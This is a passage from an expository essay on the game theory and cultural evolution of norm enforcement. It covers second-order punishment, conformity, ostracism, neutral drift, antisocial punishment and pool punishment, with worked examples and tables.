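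Bendor and Swistak first try adding a rule against leniency, but the revised strategy can lose to a mixture that includes the original strategy, whose players punish defectors but stay on good terms with the lenient. Adding a rule against those players creates the same problem one level up. They concede that a code with a separate rule for each level looks "completely utopian" as an account of how people think. One might even call the infinite recursion a mathematical trick.

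Their answer is a strategy called conformity. Everyone starts as a friend and remains one by cooperating with all friends and defecting against all foes. Anyone who does otherwise permanently becomes a foe. Conformity in this sense does not mean copying the majority. A trade blacklist could work similarly if anyone who traded with a listed firm also went on the list. Traders would only need to check the list, however long the chain of violations behind it. The strategy answers the objection about complexity, because nobody has to think through an infinite series of punishments, but it does not show that people actually follow such a rule.

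Once enough players conform and the future matters enough, no small group of invaders can do better than those who follow the strategy. Neutral drift is still possible because the strategy cannot drive out newcomers who behave in exactly the same way.

### Enforcement among strangers

In a large population, people may seldom meet the same partner twice. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved a folk theorem for this situation. If each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically, it can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome. A stranger can see from the label who is due for punishment. If failing to punish also changes a person's label, the rule from the group of 21 can work between people who have never met.

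Without labels, a community can rely on what game theorists call contagion. Someone who suffers a defection stops cooperating with later partners, who then stop cooperating too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe this as a way to support cooperation in large groups whose members know little about one another's past. The threat of cooperation breaking down everywhere deters defectors, but if someone does defect, most of the people who suffer will have done nothing wrong.

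### Ostracism when the end is known

All these results assume that nobody knows which round will be the last. If the group of 21 knew, its members would have no reason to fine anyone in that round, and the threat that supports cooperation in the earlier rounds would disappear. In *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) found an exception for groups that can expel members.

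In one thought experiment, a tribe has decided to expel anyone who skips the hunt. The first offender, Uurguu, argues that the tribe should forgive him, since he will hunt tomorrow and everyone will have more meat if he stays. The tribe expels him at once. The puzzle is why it would do so, given that he is right about the meat.

In their model, each round begins with a vote on whom to exclude, and a single vote excludes a member for that round. The remaining members then decide whether to cooperate. Members must vote against anyone who defected, anyone who failed to vote against a defector, anyone who failed to vote against that person, and so on. They must also vote against anyone who cast an unprovoked vote.

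Everyone defects in the final round, because no punishment can follow. The group therefore loses nothing by expelling a member just before it, but the expelled member loses the value of belonging, which exists even when nobody cooperates. This makes the threat of expulsion credible in the last vote and deters defection in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

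In earlier rounds the group does lose a useful member. But if at least two others can vote, one person who refuses will not save the offender and will be expelled next. The scheme is stable if a member loses more by being expelled than by cooperating and players discount the future only slightly.

The arrangement also depends on voting being free. In the last vote, members are indifferent between expelling an offender and not, so even a small cost, such as a tax to pay for a prison, would make the arrangement collapse. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen suggest that "a little morality", a slight pleasure in expelling wrongdoers, would lead members to expel offenders and could outweigh a small cost. It would also rule out the other equilibrium in their game, in which everyone always defects and nobody expels anyone.

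### Cooperation or anything else

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson brought the idea into evolutionary theory in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). In earlier models, people responded to defection by withdrawing their own cooperation, which also hurts other cooperators and works badly in large groups. Boyd and Richerson considered punishment aimed only at offenders.

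Boyd and Richerson (1992) found two ways in which punishment could support cooperation. First, if a punisher gains more from the resulting cooperation than it loses by punishing, punishers can spread without any second-order punishment. However, Henrich and Boyd (2001) report that these punishers cannot exceed a modest frequency, because cooperators who do not punish exploit them. Second, individuals can follow a "moralistic" strategy, in which they cooperate, punish anyone who does not, and punish anyone who fails to punish. This strategy can be evolutionarily stable, even in a large group, if those who are punished lose enough.

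In the group of 21, "costly enough" means that the loss of 10 × δ must exceed whatever a member could save by breaking the rule. This condition does not depend on whether contributions benefit the other members. If the rule required each member to burn 2 points every round instead of contributing them, all the numbers in the earlier table would stay the same, and each member would still do best to obey and to punish anyone who did not. With a δ of 0.9, the group could enforce any demand that cost a member less than 5 points a round, even in the worst case of 20 offenders. Boyd and Richerson also concluded that moralistic punishment can stabilise any individually costly behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group, which explains the "anything else" in their title.

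Hirshleifer and Rasmusen gave an example of a harmful custom. Six players play two rounds and would earn 200 each if they all behaved as they preferred. But if they expel anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, they all follow it and earn only 125 each. A player who broke it alone would get 40 and then lose 150 through expulsion. They mentioned refusing to hire Black workers as one custom that people might sustain this way. An employer who privately thought the custom wrong might still follow it for fear of losing the other employers' trade.

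Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, made a similar point about everyday life in the 2009 essay *Tolerate Tolerance*. He argued that people with high standards may reasonably criticise bad thinking but should not punish friends for being more forgiving. He considered punishing non-punishers much more dangerous than ordinary punishment, because it can keep a group in an arrangement that harms everyone in it.

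Bendor and Swistak are somewhat more optimistic. They also prove that harmful norms can be stable, but find that efficient norms are more robust, so groups tend to drift towards them in the long run.

A group may also have no norm, because universal defection remains an equilibrium. The theory explains how a norm can last once people expect others to enforce it, but explains much less about how that expectation forms or which norm people settle on.

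### Mistakes and missing information

The harm mistakes do under these strategies depends on how quickly the strategies forgive. Suppose each member of the group of 21 has a 1% chance of breaking the rule by accident in any round. For each accident, the offender loses 10 and the others lose 4 in total. The average loss is about 0.14 per member per round, which the group can probably sustain. Under Bendor and Swistak's conformity strategy, however, one accident makes a person a foe permanently. At the same error rate, about 13 of the 21 would be foes after 100 rounds, and the remaining friends would have to shun most of the group.

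Disagreement about who broke the rule does more damage. Suppose Ben did fine Anna, but only 10 of the other members saw it. The 10 who missed it fine Ben. In the next round, they fine the 10 who did not join in, while Ben and those 10 fine the 10 who fined him, for punishing an innocent person. That makes 210 fines in one round, at a total cost of 147 points, or 7 for each member. Both sides now have new offenders to punish, although everyone has followed the rule as they understood it.

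*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) showed that players can sustain cooperation with unreliable evidence if they all see the same evidence and it can distinguish one player's violation from another's. Evidence of a failure to punish may not meet the second condition. If the members can see only that Anna paid 9.5 in fines instead of 10, they know that one of them let her off, but not which one.

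## Why enforcement gets cheaper at higher orders

In the group of 21, fining Carla for letting Ben off costs as much as fining Anna for keeping her contribution. But fines like Carla's are needed far less often, because three people have to break the rule in a row. If people break it only by mistake, each further level of punishment costs less over time than the one below. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, argue that the cost soon becomes so small that even a slight tendency to copy the majority outweighs it.

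### Mistakes on top of mistakes

In their model, groups of *N* people play a game with a fixed number of stages. At stage 0, each member can pay *C* to contribute to a public good. At stage 1, members can punish those who did not contribute. At stage 2, they can punish those who did not punish at stage 1, and so on up to stage *i*, the last. Punishing someone costs the punisher φ and the target a larger amount, ρ. Anyone who means to contribute or punish fails to do so with probability *e*. A separate trait governs each stage, so, unlike Axelrod's players, a person can punish defectors without punishing non-punishers.

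After the game, people tend to copy behaviour that earns more and behaviour that is common. Copying common behaviour is called conformist transmission. In an example from *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), a conformist who sees three out of four people do the same thing copies those three with a probability of more than three quarters.

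Let *p* be the share of people who contribute, or who punish at a particular stage. It changes by

Δ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − α)βΔ*b* + α(2*p* − 1)]

where Δ*b* is how much more these people earn than the rest, β rescales that difference to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. Conformity raises *p* when it is above one half and lowers it when it is below.

Without punishment, α, the strength of conformity, would have to exceed 0.5 to keep people contributing, even if everyone contributed at the start. Henrich and Boyd think this extremely unlikely, because people who conformed that strongly would never take up a useful new practice.

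Punishing is much easier to sustain than contributing. A contributor loses *C* in every round, but if nearly everyone contributes, a punisher loses φ only when someone fails to. That happens *Ne* times a round on average, so punishers earn about *Ne*φ less than cooperators who do not punish. The factor β divides this difference by roughly *N*ρ, which is what a person loses if the whole group punishes them. The result is *e*φ/ρ, and conformity has to be about that strong to keep people punishing.

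A stage 2 punisher pays only if one person slips at stage 0 and another then slips at stage 1, which multiplies the expected cost by *Ne* again. The conformity needed at stage *i* is therefore approximately

αᵢ ≈ (*e*φ/ρ)(*Ne*)ⁱ⁻¹

The table applies the formula to a group of 20 in which people make mistakes 1% of the time and a punisher loses a third as much as the target.

| Stage | Whom members punish | Average occasions per round | Conformity needed (α) |
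|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defectors | 0.2 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | Those who did not punish a defector | 0.04 | 0.00067 |
| 3 | Those who did not punish a non-punisher | 0.008 | 0.00013 |

If α were 0.01, people would keep punishing defectors even without second-order punishment. But these figures assume that almost everyone already contributes. If a fifth of the population defected, stage 1 alone would need an α of about 0.065, roughly twenty times what it needs when almost everyone contributes.

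### From the last stage down to cooperation

Payoffs alone can never sustain punishment at the last stage. The game ends there, so nobody can punish those who fail to punish, and they always get a slightly higher payoff than those who do. Adding stages shrinks this advantage but never removes it. With enough stages, however, any amount of conformity will outweigh it.

Punishment at each stage enforces behaviour at the stage before it. Suppose conformity keeps punishment common at stage 3 in the group of 20. Anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher at stage 2 then saves φ but loses about 20ρ, or 60φ. Punishing at stage 2 now has the higher payoff, so people who don't punish at stage 1 end up worse off, and in turn so do defectors.

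In Henrich and Boyd's equations, non-punishers incur these fines in every round, even when there is nothing to punish. If they incurred them only after actually failing to punish someone, punishing would still be the better choice whenever an occasion arose, but payoffs would do less to maintain the habit of punishing while violations were rare.

The final step, from punishment to cooperation, fails if contributing costs more than the total fines the group imposes on a non-contributor. Conformity can make up the difference. If the fines came to 90% of the cost of contributing, *C*, a conformity strength α of about 0.09 would keep people contributing. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this could help explain why Americans pay more tax than they would from fear of punishment alone.

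### Large groups

The thresholds fall quickly only if *Ne* is well below 1. In a group of 200 with the same error rate, *Ne* is 2, and the formula gives thresholds of 0.0033, 0.0067 and 0.013 for the first three stages, so higher stages would require more conformity. Henrich and Boyd limit their claim to cases where *e* is less than 1/*N*.

The increase comes from an approximation in the formula, which uses the average number of mistakes in place of the probability that somebody makes one. That probability cannot exceed 1. For 200 people it is 0.87, so each threshold is actually lower than the one before, but only by about 13%. At that rate, the group would need about two dozen stages to reach the level that a group of 20 reaches in three, and it is hard to imagine people keeping track of so many.

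This matters only if conformity is too weak to sustain punishment at stage 1, where the threshold does not depend on group size.

### Competition between groups

Conformity stabilizes whatever behavior is common, even when nobody contributes or punishes. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that their model therefore does not by itself explain why most groups would cooperate. To explain that, they appeal to cultural group selection, in which cooperative groups grow faster, win wars or attract imitators from less successful groups.

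*The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) describes a simulation of this kind without conformity. It starts with one group of punishers and 127 groups of defectors. People copy those who earn more, usually within their own group. In each period, a group has a 1.5% chance of a conflict with another. The group with fewer defectors is more likely to win, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.

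Contributing lowers an individual's payoff by 0.2 however many others defect. Punishing lowers it by almost as much when everyone else defects, but this loss shrinks in proportion to the number of defectors. When the only defections are mistakes, at a rate of 2%, punishers earn 0.004 less than cooperators who don't punish. Competition between groups can offset this gap far more easily than the 0.2 that contributors lose relative to unpunished defectors.

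Mesoudi's programming tutorial *Model 11* recreates the simulation. The table shows the average share of people who were cooperators or punishers over the last 1,000 of 2,000 periods.

| Version of the simulation | Share cooperating |
|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 0.84 |
| Groups of 32 | 0.70 |
| Groups of 32, no punishment | 0.10 |
| Groups of 32, no conflict between groups | 0.16 |
| Groups of 32, 5% of copying between groups instead of 1% | 0.42 |

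Each figure comes from a single run, whereas the original study averaged ten runs and included groups of up to 256. In both, cooperation declined as groups grew, unless conflict was frequent. More copying between groups also reduced cooperation, because it made groups more alike, and conflict cannot favour cooperative groups if all groups are alike.

Guzmán, Rodríguez-Sickert and Rowthorn (2007), in *When in Rome, do as the Romans do*, added conformists to the 2003 simulation. Cooperation reached a very high level and rose with group size, up to groups of 1,024. It stayed high when they halved the rate of conflict or raised migration to 5%. A conformist who joins a group of punishers starts punishing at once, so these newcomers do not reduce the share of punishers. But the conformists always adopt their group's most common behaviour, so the result does not show that the slight conformity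 in Henrich and Boyd's model would be enough to sustain such cooperation.

Punishment may persist without fighting between groups. *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity* (Bowles and Gintis, 2003) simulates groups in which punishers expel shirkers, who then live alone for a time. The population started as 20 groups of 20 selfish people and settled at roughly equal numbers of punishers, cooperators who don't punish, and selfish people, although universal selfishness was the only stable state within any one group. Groups still competed to some extent, because those that fell below six members disbanded and migrants from the largest groups took over their sites.

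### The dispute over group selection

Anyone who punishes in the 2003 simulation also contributes, because a single trait covers both. Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007), in *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?*, studied a genetic model in which people could inherit punishing and contributing separately. When selection was too weak to keep the traits together, punishers who were initially rare could not spread among defectors unless punishing benefited the punisher directly.

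In reply, Boyd and his co-authors reran their simulation with people copying whether to contribute from one person and whether to punish from another. Punishment still evolved in groups of 128 with 1% migration, as long as people readily copied those who earned more. When that tendency was weak compared with migration, punishment did not evolve, as Lehmann and colleagues had predicted.

Whether conformity helps cooperation evolve is also disputed. In *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, Lehmann and Feldman (2008) found that conformity makes helping less likely to evolve. When helpers are rare in the population, they are usually a minority in their own group too, so conformists copy the non-helpers. Boyd and colleagues objected that groups in this model dissolve and mix completely in every generation, so a cooperative group cannot last long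 enough for conformity to protect it. The model also has no punishment, so it does not test Henrich and Boyd's claim about higher stages.

How groups compete also matters. In the simulations for *Cultural evolution of cooperation* (2013), conformity sometimes helped cooperation when successful groups replaced others, but hindered or prevented it when success spread by contagion. This is a problem for Henrich and Boyd's idea that imitation between neighbouring groups might be an important way for cooperation to spread. Boyd and colleagues accept that imitation is not always enough. When people strongly favour whatever already works well in their own group, a better norm may stay confined to the group where it began. In their simulations, such a norm spreads if groups without it die out more often, or if people imitate only a few neighbouring groups.

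They argue that their assumptions fit the evidence better than their critics', since new norms often spread through a society in less than a generation, and neighbouring peoples a few kilometres apart can have very different moral systems. This evidence supports the claim that culture can keep groups different, but it does not show that competition between groups preserved punishment. The theory also needs one group to become cooperative in some other way. Boyd and colleagues imagine a lakeside village where a change in the weather turns a few cooperative fishermen into the main providers of food. Others copy their fishing and pick up their habit of cooperating along with it.

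*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) reports an experiment that tested a prediction of the theory. People punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, while antisocial punishment did not change. This fits the theory, but it shows how people respond to competition now, and they could have acquired that response in other ways. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* (Espín, Brañas Garza and colleagues, 2022) describes a rival account, in which people punish to deter others from mistreating them. Punishment would then benefit the punisher, so there would be less need for group selection to explain it.

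### Do people conform when they punish?

Henrich and Boyd cite experiments in which people followed the majority in judging what they saw, in voting and in sharing a common resource. They concede that much of this work does not show whether people were learning from the majority or trying to avoid looking deviant. They cite no experiment on whether people copy the majority in deciding whether to punish, let alone whether to punish a non-punisher.

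Copying may also have little effect on cooperation. *Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* (2021) found in an experiment that people copied successful players, but the effect was small compared with their general willingness to cooperate.

Baum and Richerson's laboratory experiment comes closer to the question, since each generation of participants passed advice about punishing to the next. Depending on the condition, punishing cost from zero to five cents, and each defector lost ten. How often people punished depended strongly on this small cost, which suggests that tradition did not simply override payoffs. In one series where punishing cost a cent, punishment had died out by the fourth generation after the founding group. Conformity would have kept it at zero, but it recovered. In the last seven generations, an average of five people out of ten chose to punish. Participants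 could urge one another to punish, and Henrich and Boyd's model does not include this kind of persuasion.

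## How enforcement decays when violations become rare

Henrich and Boyd see rare violations as helping to sustain enforcement, because punishers then sacrifice little. But rare violations also expose enforcement to neutral drift. When nobody defects, punishers and cooperators who don't punish earn the same payoff, so chance can erode the willingness to punish while everyone still obeys the norm, and the loss goes unnoticed until someone defects.

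### How many punishers are enough

In the group of 21, defecting loses money when more than four of the other 20 members are punishers. The same payoffs give a threshold for a large population whose members meet in random groups of 21. If *p* is the share of punishers, a defector saves 2 and can expect to lose 0.5 × 20 × *p* to fines, so defecting is worthwhile as long as

*p* < 2 / (0.5 × 20) = 0.2

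When more than 20% of people are punishers, a rare defector earns less than everyone else and defection dies out, but with fewer punishers the defector earns more and others start to defect too.

If 60% of the population are punishers and the rest are cooperators who do not punish, both types earn −2, so the share of punishers rises and falls at random. Starting from 60%, it is equally likely to reach 20% or 100% first. Even at 100%, a single newcomer who does not punish can start the drift again.

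The table shows a population that has drifted down to 15% punishers when 1% of its members begin to defect. Each strategy's share then grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff.

| Punishers | Non-punishing cooperators | Defectors | A defector earns | A non-punishing cooperator earns | A punisher earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | None yet | −6 | −2 | −2 |
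| 15% | 84% | 1% | −1.5 | −2 | −2.04 |
| 10% | 82% | 8% | −1 | −2 | −2.3 |
| 5% | 73% | 22% | −0.5 | −2 | −2.9 |
| 1% | 49% | 50% | −0.1 | −2 | −4 |

Chance moves the population from the first row to the second, and selection drives the later changes. At first, defectors are only half a point ahead. As they spread, punishers lose more points and decline faster, which makes defecting even safer. By the last row, half the population still contributes, but almost nobody punishes defectors.

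Harsher fines do little to prevent this. If each fine were 1 instead of 0.5, only 10% of the population would need to be punishers to sustain the norm. But a population that starts with 60% punishers would still have a 44% chance of drifting down to 10% before it reached 100%, compared with a 50% chance of drifting down to the old threshold under the smaller fine.

### Many equilibria, not all of them safe

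Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, found a threshold of this kind in a model of people who share a forest or a fishery. Users either restrain themselves or take too much, and some of the restrained users also punish those who take too much. Nobody in the model punishes non-punishers. Sethi and Somanathan cite studies of fishing communities where this second-order punishment seems unlikely or does not happen.

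Every mixture without overusers is an equilibrium in their model, from all punishers to none. Only part of this range is stable, however. A small group of overusers dies out if the share of punishers is greater than

gain from overuse / (loss from one punishment × number of users)

which is the formula that gives 20% in the example. A population made up entirely of overusers is always stable.

A population that recovers from a shock returns to the stable range with a smaller share of punishers, because punishing defectors leaves punishers worse off than cooperators who don't punish. If 5% of a population with 60% punishers suddenly defected, the defectors would die out and the share of punishers would settle at about 59%. If the population had only 25% punishers, the same shock would push their share below 20% before the defectors died out, and the norm would collapse.

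The formula omits the cost of punishing because that cost is close to zero when there is hardly anyone to punish. The cost does affect how large a shock the norm can survive. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers increase their share if they make up more than 43%. If punishing cost twice as much, the threshold would be 56%.

The threshold can also rise while the share of punishers stays the same. If punishment bothered people less, so that each fine lowered their payoff by only 0.2, the norm would need 50% punishers. A population with 40% would keep behaving as before until a few people defected. Sethi and Somanathan expect the threshold to rise when villagers form ties elsewhere and care less about local ostracism, or when the resource becomes more valuable or easier to harvest. Once the norm had collapsed, reversing these changes would not restore it, because overuse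 would then be stable.

Their historical case is the forests of Kumaun in northern India, where villages had long controlled their own woods. The colonial government took over large areas between 1911 and 1917, which led to protests and huge fires. In 1925 it opened the less valuable oak forests to every resident of Kumaun with almost no restrictions. Villagers began cutting in areas that had belonged to others, and by 1931 the conservator of forests wrote that the oak was "melting away in Kumaun like an iceberg on the equator". The case shows how fast a norm can fail once punishment loses its force. But the government had put the law on the side of those who broke with custom, so this is not an example of drift.

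### What speeds up the decay

Drift is faster in small populations. If everyone in each generation copies a randomly chosen member of the one before, a share of 60% typically changes by about 5 percentage points per generation among 100 people, but by only half a point among 10,000. A drop from 60% to 20% therefore takes about a hundred times as long in the larger population. Sethi and Somanathan estimate that most local commons have between a few tens and a few hundred users, so drift could matter there.

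They expected random shocks to overturn an established norm only very rarely, which is plausible if many people have to act against their own interest at the same time. But nobody loses anything by giving up punishment while the norm holds, so the change can happen one person at a time.

Newcomers can speed up the decay or stop it, depending on which strategies they follow. In one of Sethi and Somanathan's numerical examples, newcomers constantly replace some of the population. A third of them punish defectors, a third cooperate without punishing, and a third defect. The population can then settle at about 44% punishers and 56% non-punishing cooperators, with fewer than 1% defectors, because new punishers replace those who stop punishing. If all the newcomers were defectors, the norm would eventually fail.

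When people sometimes fail to contribute by mistake, the share of punishers declines steadily instead of drifting at random. If each member of the group of 21 makes this mistake 1% of the time, a punisher spends an average of 0.04 more per round than a cooperator who doesn't punish. At that rate, the punishers' share takes about 11 times as long to fall from 60% to 15% as the defectors' share takes to grow from 1% to 50% in the table.

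Upkeep has a similar effect, even when nobody makes mistakes. Punishers may have to patrol a forest or keep a boat ready whether or not anyone offends. If this lowers their payoff by 0.05 a round, they always earn less than non-punishing cooperators, and no mixture of the two is an equilibrium any longer. Sethi and Somanathan's result depends on punishers losing nothing when nobody offends. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) describes the same effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same when they meet, so a population can drift from one to the other and become vulnerable to defectors. If tit for tat's greater complexity slightly lowers its payoff, unconditional cooperators take over by selection rather than drift.

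### The option to stay out

A collapsed norm may recover if people can leave the common project. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) models a population of 100 in which five people at a time are offered a place in a public goods game. Those who decline get a fixed income of 1. Contributing costs 1, and the game triples the contributions and divides them among the participants. Each player nets 2 if all five join and contribute, and nothing if all five defect. Each punisher can pay 0.3 to fine a defector 1.

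When defectors are common, people who stay out do better and others copy them, so groups shrink. In a group of two, a contributor gets back 1.5 for every 1 contributed, which makes contributing worthwhile even for a selfish person. Cooperators or punishers can then spread. If non-punishing cooperators spread, groups grow again and defectors return, but if punishers spread, defectors cannot return until drift has replaced the punishers with non-punishing cooperators.

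The table shows the share of time the population spends in each state when new strategies appear very rarely.

| Version of the game | Punishers | Non-punishing cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, with punishment of defectors | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| Compulsory, with punishment of defectors | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| Optional, without punishment | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
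| Optional, with punishment of defectors and non-participants | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

The option to stay out does not make enforcement last longer. Whether or not the game is compulsory, a single non-punishing cooperator has a 1% chance of taking over a population of 100 punishers, because with no payoff difference each member is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone ends up copying. After a collapse into defection, however, the population can recover only if the game is optional. Punishing people who stay out makes an established norm more secure but also prevents this recovery, so the population spends much less time in the punisher state.

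Hauert and colleagues also let punishers fine cooperators who did not punish, but this made little difference. When new strategies are rare, punishers, non-punishing cooperators and defectors seldom exist at the same time, so punishers seldom see a cooperator fail to punish a defector. An earlier model by the political scientist James Fowler avoided this problem by letting punishers fine non-punishers even when nobody had defected. Hauert and colleagues objected that nobody could know who the non-punishers were in that case.

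The exception in their compulsory game is that punishers prevail if people often try new strategies. Hauert and colleagues attribute this to the resulting defectors, who keep the punishers active. This explanation seems incomplete, because each defection only puts the punishers further behind unless someone punishes non-punishers. Frequent experimentation also creates new punishers, as in Sethi and Somanathan's example, and that may be what sustains the norm.

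Recovery through the optional game also requires people who are willing to risk joining a project that has already failed. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) assumed that people who had stayed out were reluctant to try joining, perhaps because joining was risky. When they were reluctant enough, staying out became more common than taking part.

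### When defectors and outsiders punish too

In all the models so far, only people who contribute can punish. Laboratory experiments also find antisocial punishment, which is aimed at those who comply or contribute. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, asked what would happen in the optional game if anyone could punish anyone. Each player cooperates, defects or stays out, and separately decides whether to punish cooperators, defectors and those who stay out. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 24, strategies.

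Across 100,000 random combinations of payoffs, cooperation averaged 34% without punishment and 87% when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished. When all 24 strategies were available, the average fell back to 34%, and cooperation reached half the population in fewer than 2% of the combinations.

In Hauert and colleagues' model, cooperation can recover because defectors normally give way to people who stay out, who then give way to cooperators. Punishment can block both steps if defectors punish people who stay out and people who stay out punish cooperators. Every strategy can then defend itself, so punishment protects whichever one is common, consistent with Boyd and Richerson's finding that punishment can stabilize cooperation "or anything else".

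In Rand and Nowak's model, heavy fines do not help cooperators, because every group can use them to keep out its rivals. Neutral drift between punishers and non-punishers then largely determines the outcome. Cooperation rose above 65% only when the public good was very productive and punishment was very weak. The average fine in those cases was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all parameter combinations.

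García and Traulsen (2012), in *Leaving the loners alone*, showed that the result depends on whether people who stay out can punish or be punished. They ruled out both, which left nine strategies. Cooperation returned to the high level in Hauert and colleagues' model, even though defectors could still punish cooperators. This makes sense because defectors can no longer stop others from leaving, and those who leave can no longer stop cooperators from spreading.

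García and Traulsen (2025) compared all three sets of strategies. When payoffs strongly influenced whom people copied, the sets of four and nine gave the same level of cooperation, but the set of 24 did not. They argue that researchers should justify limiting the strategies by describing the situation they are modelling. If the common project is a hunt, someone who stayed at home may not know who shirked and so cannot punish them, but an outsider who resents the hunters might still damage their equipment. Antisocial punishment therefore does not always defeat the argument for optional participation, though the argument fails if either those who leave or those who stay can still punish the other group.

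### Free riders among the antisocial punishers

Antisocial punishment also has a second-order free-rider problem. Defectors who let other defectors punish cooperators earn more than those who do the punishing themselves. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, found that this free-riding can restore cooperation when people interact only with their neighbours.

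In one model, players occupy a square grid, and each belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Players either cooperate or defect, and either punish the other side or don't, which gives four strategies. When the public good only doubled or tripled in value, which was too little for clusters of cooperators to survive unaided, punishing cooperators always lost to punishing defectors if no other types were present. They no longer always lost when defectors who did not punish were added.

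Along the border with punishing cooperators, non-punishing defectors keep the payoff that punishing would use up, so they spread and replace the punishing defectors. The cooperators can then defeat these defectors, who do not punish them in return. A thin layer of non-punishing defectors forms around each cluster of punishing cooperators and moves outwards with it. In one demonstration, a small cluster with such a layer grew until it filled the grid, while a much larger cluster without one shrank.

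This works best when punishers give up a fairly large payoff compared with the fine, because the non-punishing defectors then keep more by comparison. If punishers give up too much, defectors win. If they give up little, punishing defectors may win, or three strategies may keep replacing one another across the grid without any dying out.

The rescue also requires a large grid. In a simulation with 640,000 players, the punishing cooperators barely survived the early stages before they took over. Szolnoki and Perc regard the outcome on a large grid as the correct one because a successful cluster has to form only once and can then spread everywhere. A village of a few hundred people may lose all its punishers before such a cluster forms. The effect does not occur in a population where everyone can meet everyone else.

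### Keeping people ready to punish

If enforcement begins to decay because nobody has anything to punish, an occasional violation might prevent the decay. Galan and Izquierdo's results for Axelrod's metanorms game support this, since defections allowed selection to raise vengefulness again. But occasional violations help only if they come early enough and there is second-order punishment.

Suppose punishers in the group of 21 also fine anyone who lets a violation pass, at the usual cost of 0.2 and with the usual loss of 0.5. After one violation, a non-punisher loses about 10 × *p*. A punisher pays 0.2 to fine the offender and about 4 × (1 − *p*) to fine the non-punishers. Punishing is the better choice if

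10 × *p* > 0.2 + 4 × (1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above 0.3. A violation therefore strengthens enforcement if more than 30% of the population punishes. Between 20% and 30%, punishers can still deter defectors, but each violation leaves fewer of them.

A group could stage violations instead of waiting for real ones, as an employer might send a fake phishing email to see who reports it. None of these models includes such tests, but the same calculation would apply as long as people could not tell a test from a real violation. The group would also learn how many punishers were left, which it cannot learn from watching people comply.

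Another remedy is to pay people a small amount for being ready to punish. When there are no violations, even a payment of 0.01 a round would give punishers the higher payoff and stop the drift. With mistakes at a rate of 1%, the payment would have to exceed 0.04. Once a collapse has begun, a small payment is no longer enough, because punishers earn about 0.9 less than non-punishing cooperators when 22% of the population defects. The slight pleasure in expelling wrongdoers that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen describe would require no payment from the group, but people can feel it only when there is a wrongdoer to expel.

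*The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020) gives some support for combining penalties with rewards. It models pool punishment, in which people pay into a common fund for punishing others. Cooperators and defectors can each have such a fund, so antisocial punishment is possible. Cooperators who paid into their fund could take over a population that began with equal shares of all the strategies, if the public good and the fund were productive enough. Punishment did not evolve if the fund spent too little of its money, or almost all of it, on punishing cooperators who had not paid in. Cooperation evolved more easily when the fund used unspent money for rewards instead of wasting it.

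Salahshour finds that when the return on contributions is smaller than the size of the group, a population of non-punishing defectors is also stable, as is one of antisocial punishers. The results above therefore do not show that the same arrangement could recover from a collapse.

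## Paying for a common enforcer and punishing together

A group that wants its members to stay ready to punish must be able to tell who is ready. Until somebody defects, peer punishers look the same as cooperators who would not punish. Under pool punishment, members pay a fee for a common enforcer, such as a village guard or a police force, before anyone offends. Everyone can then see who has not paid, even if nobody breaks the norm.

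### What a standing enforcer costs

Members pay the enforcer's fee in every round, whereas peer punishment costs nothing when nobody offends. Suppose each of the group's 21 members pays 0.1 a round for an enforcer who takes 10 from every offender, while peer punishers together spend 4 to take the same 10. The table shows what the whole group spends on enforcement over 100 rounds.

| How often each member breaks the norm | Violations in 100 rounds | Peer punishment | Pool punishment |
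|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 210 |
| 1% of the time | 21 | 84 | 210 |
| 10% of the time | 210 | 840 | 210 |

With these numbers, peer punishment and a common enforcer cost the same when members break the norm 2.5% of the time. Peer punishment is cheaper when they break it less often.

The fee, like the cost of patrolling a forest, gives second-order free riders a steady advantage. If violations happen 1% of the time, a member who doesn't pay the fee saves 10 over 100 rounds, while a cooperator who leaves peer punishment to others saves about 4. So when a pool fines only defectors, members should stop paying into it sooner than they would stop punishing each other directly.

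If the enforcer also takes 10 from anyone who hasn't paid, a non-payer saves 0.1 and loses 10 in the same round. Non-payers no longer earn the same as everyone else, so neutral drift cannot begin. *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) points out that the regress stops too. One fee covers both kinds of fine, so a member cannot pay to punish defectors without also paying to punish non-payers. A common fund creates the kind of link between the two levels of punishment that Axelrod had to assume.

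### Stability at the expense of earnings

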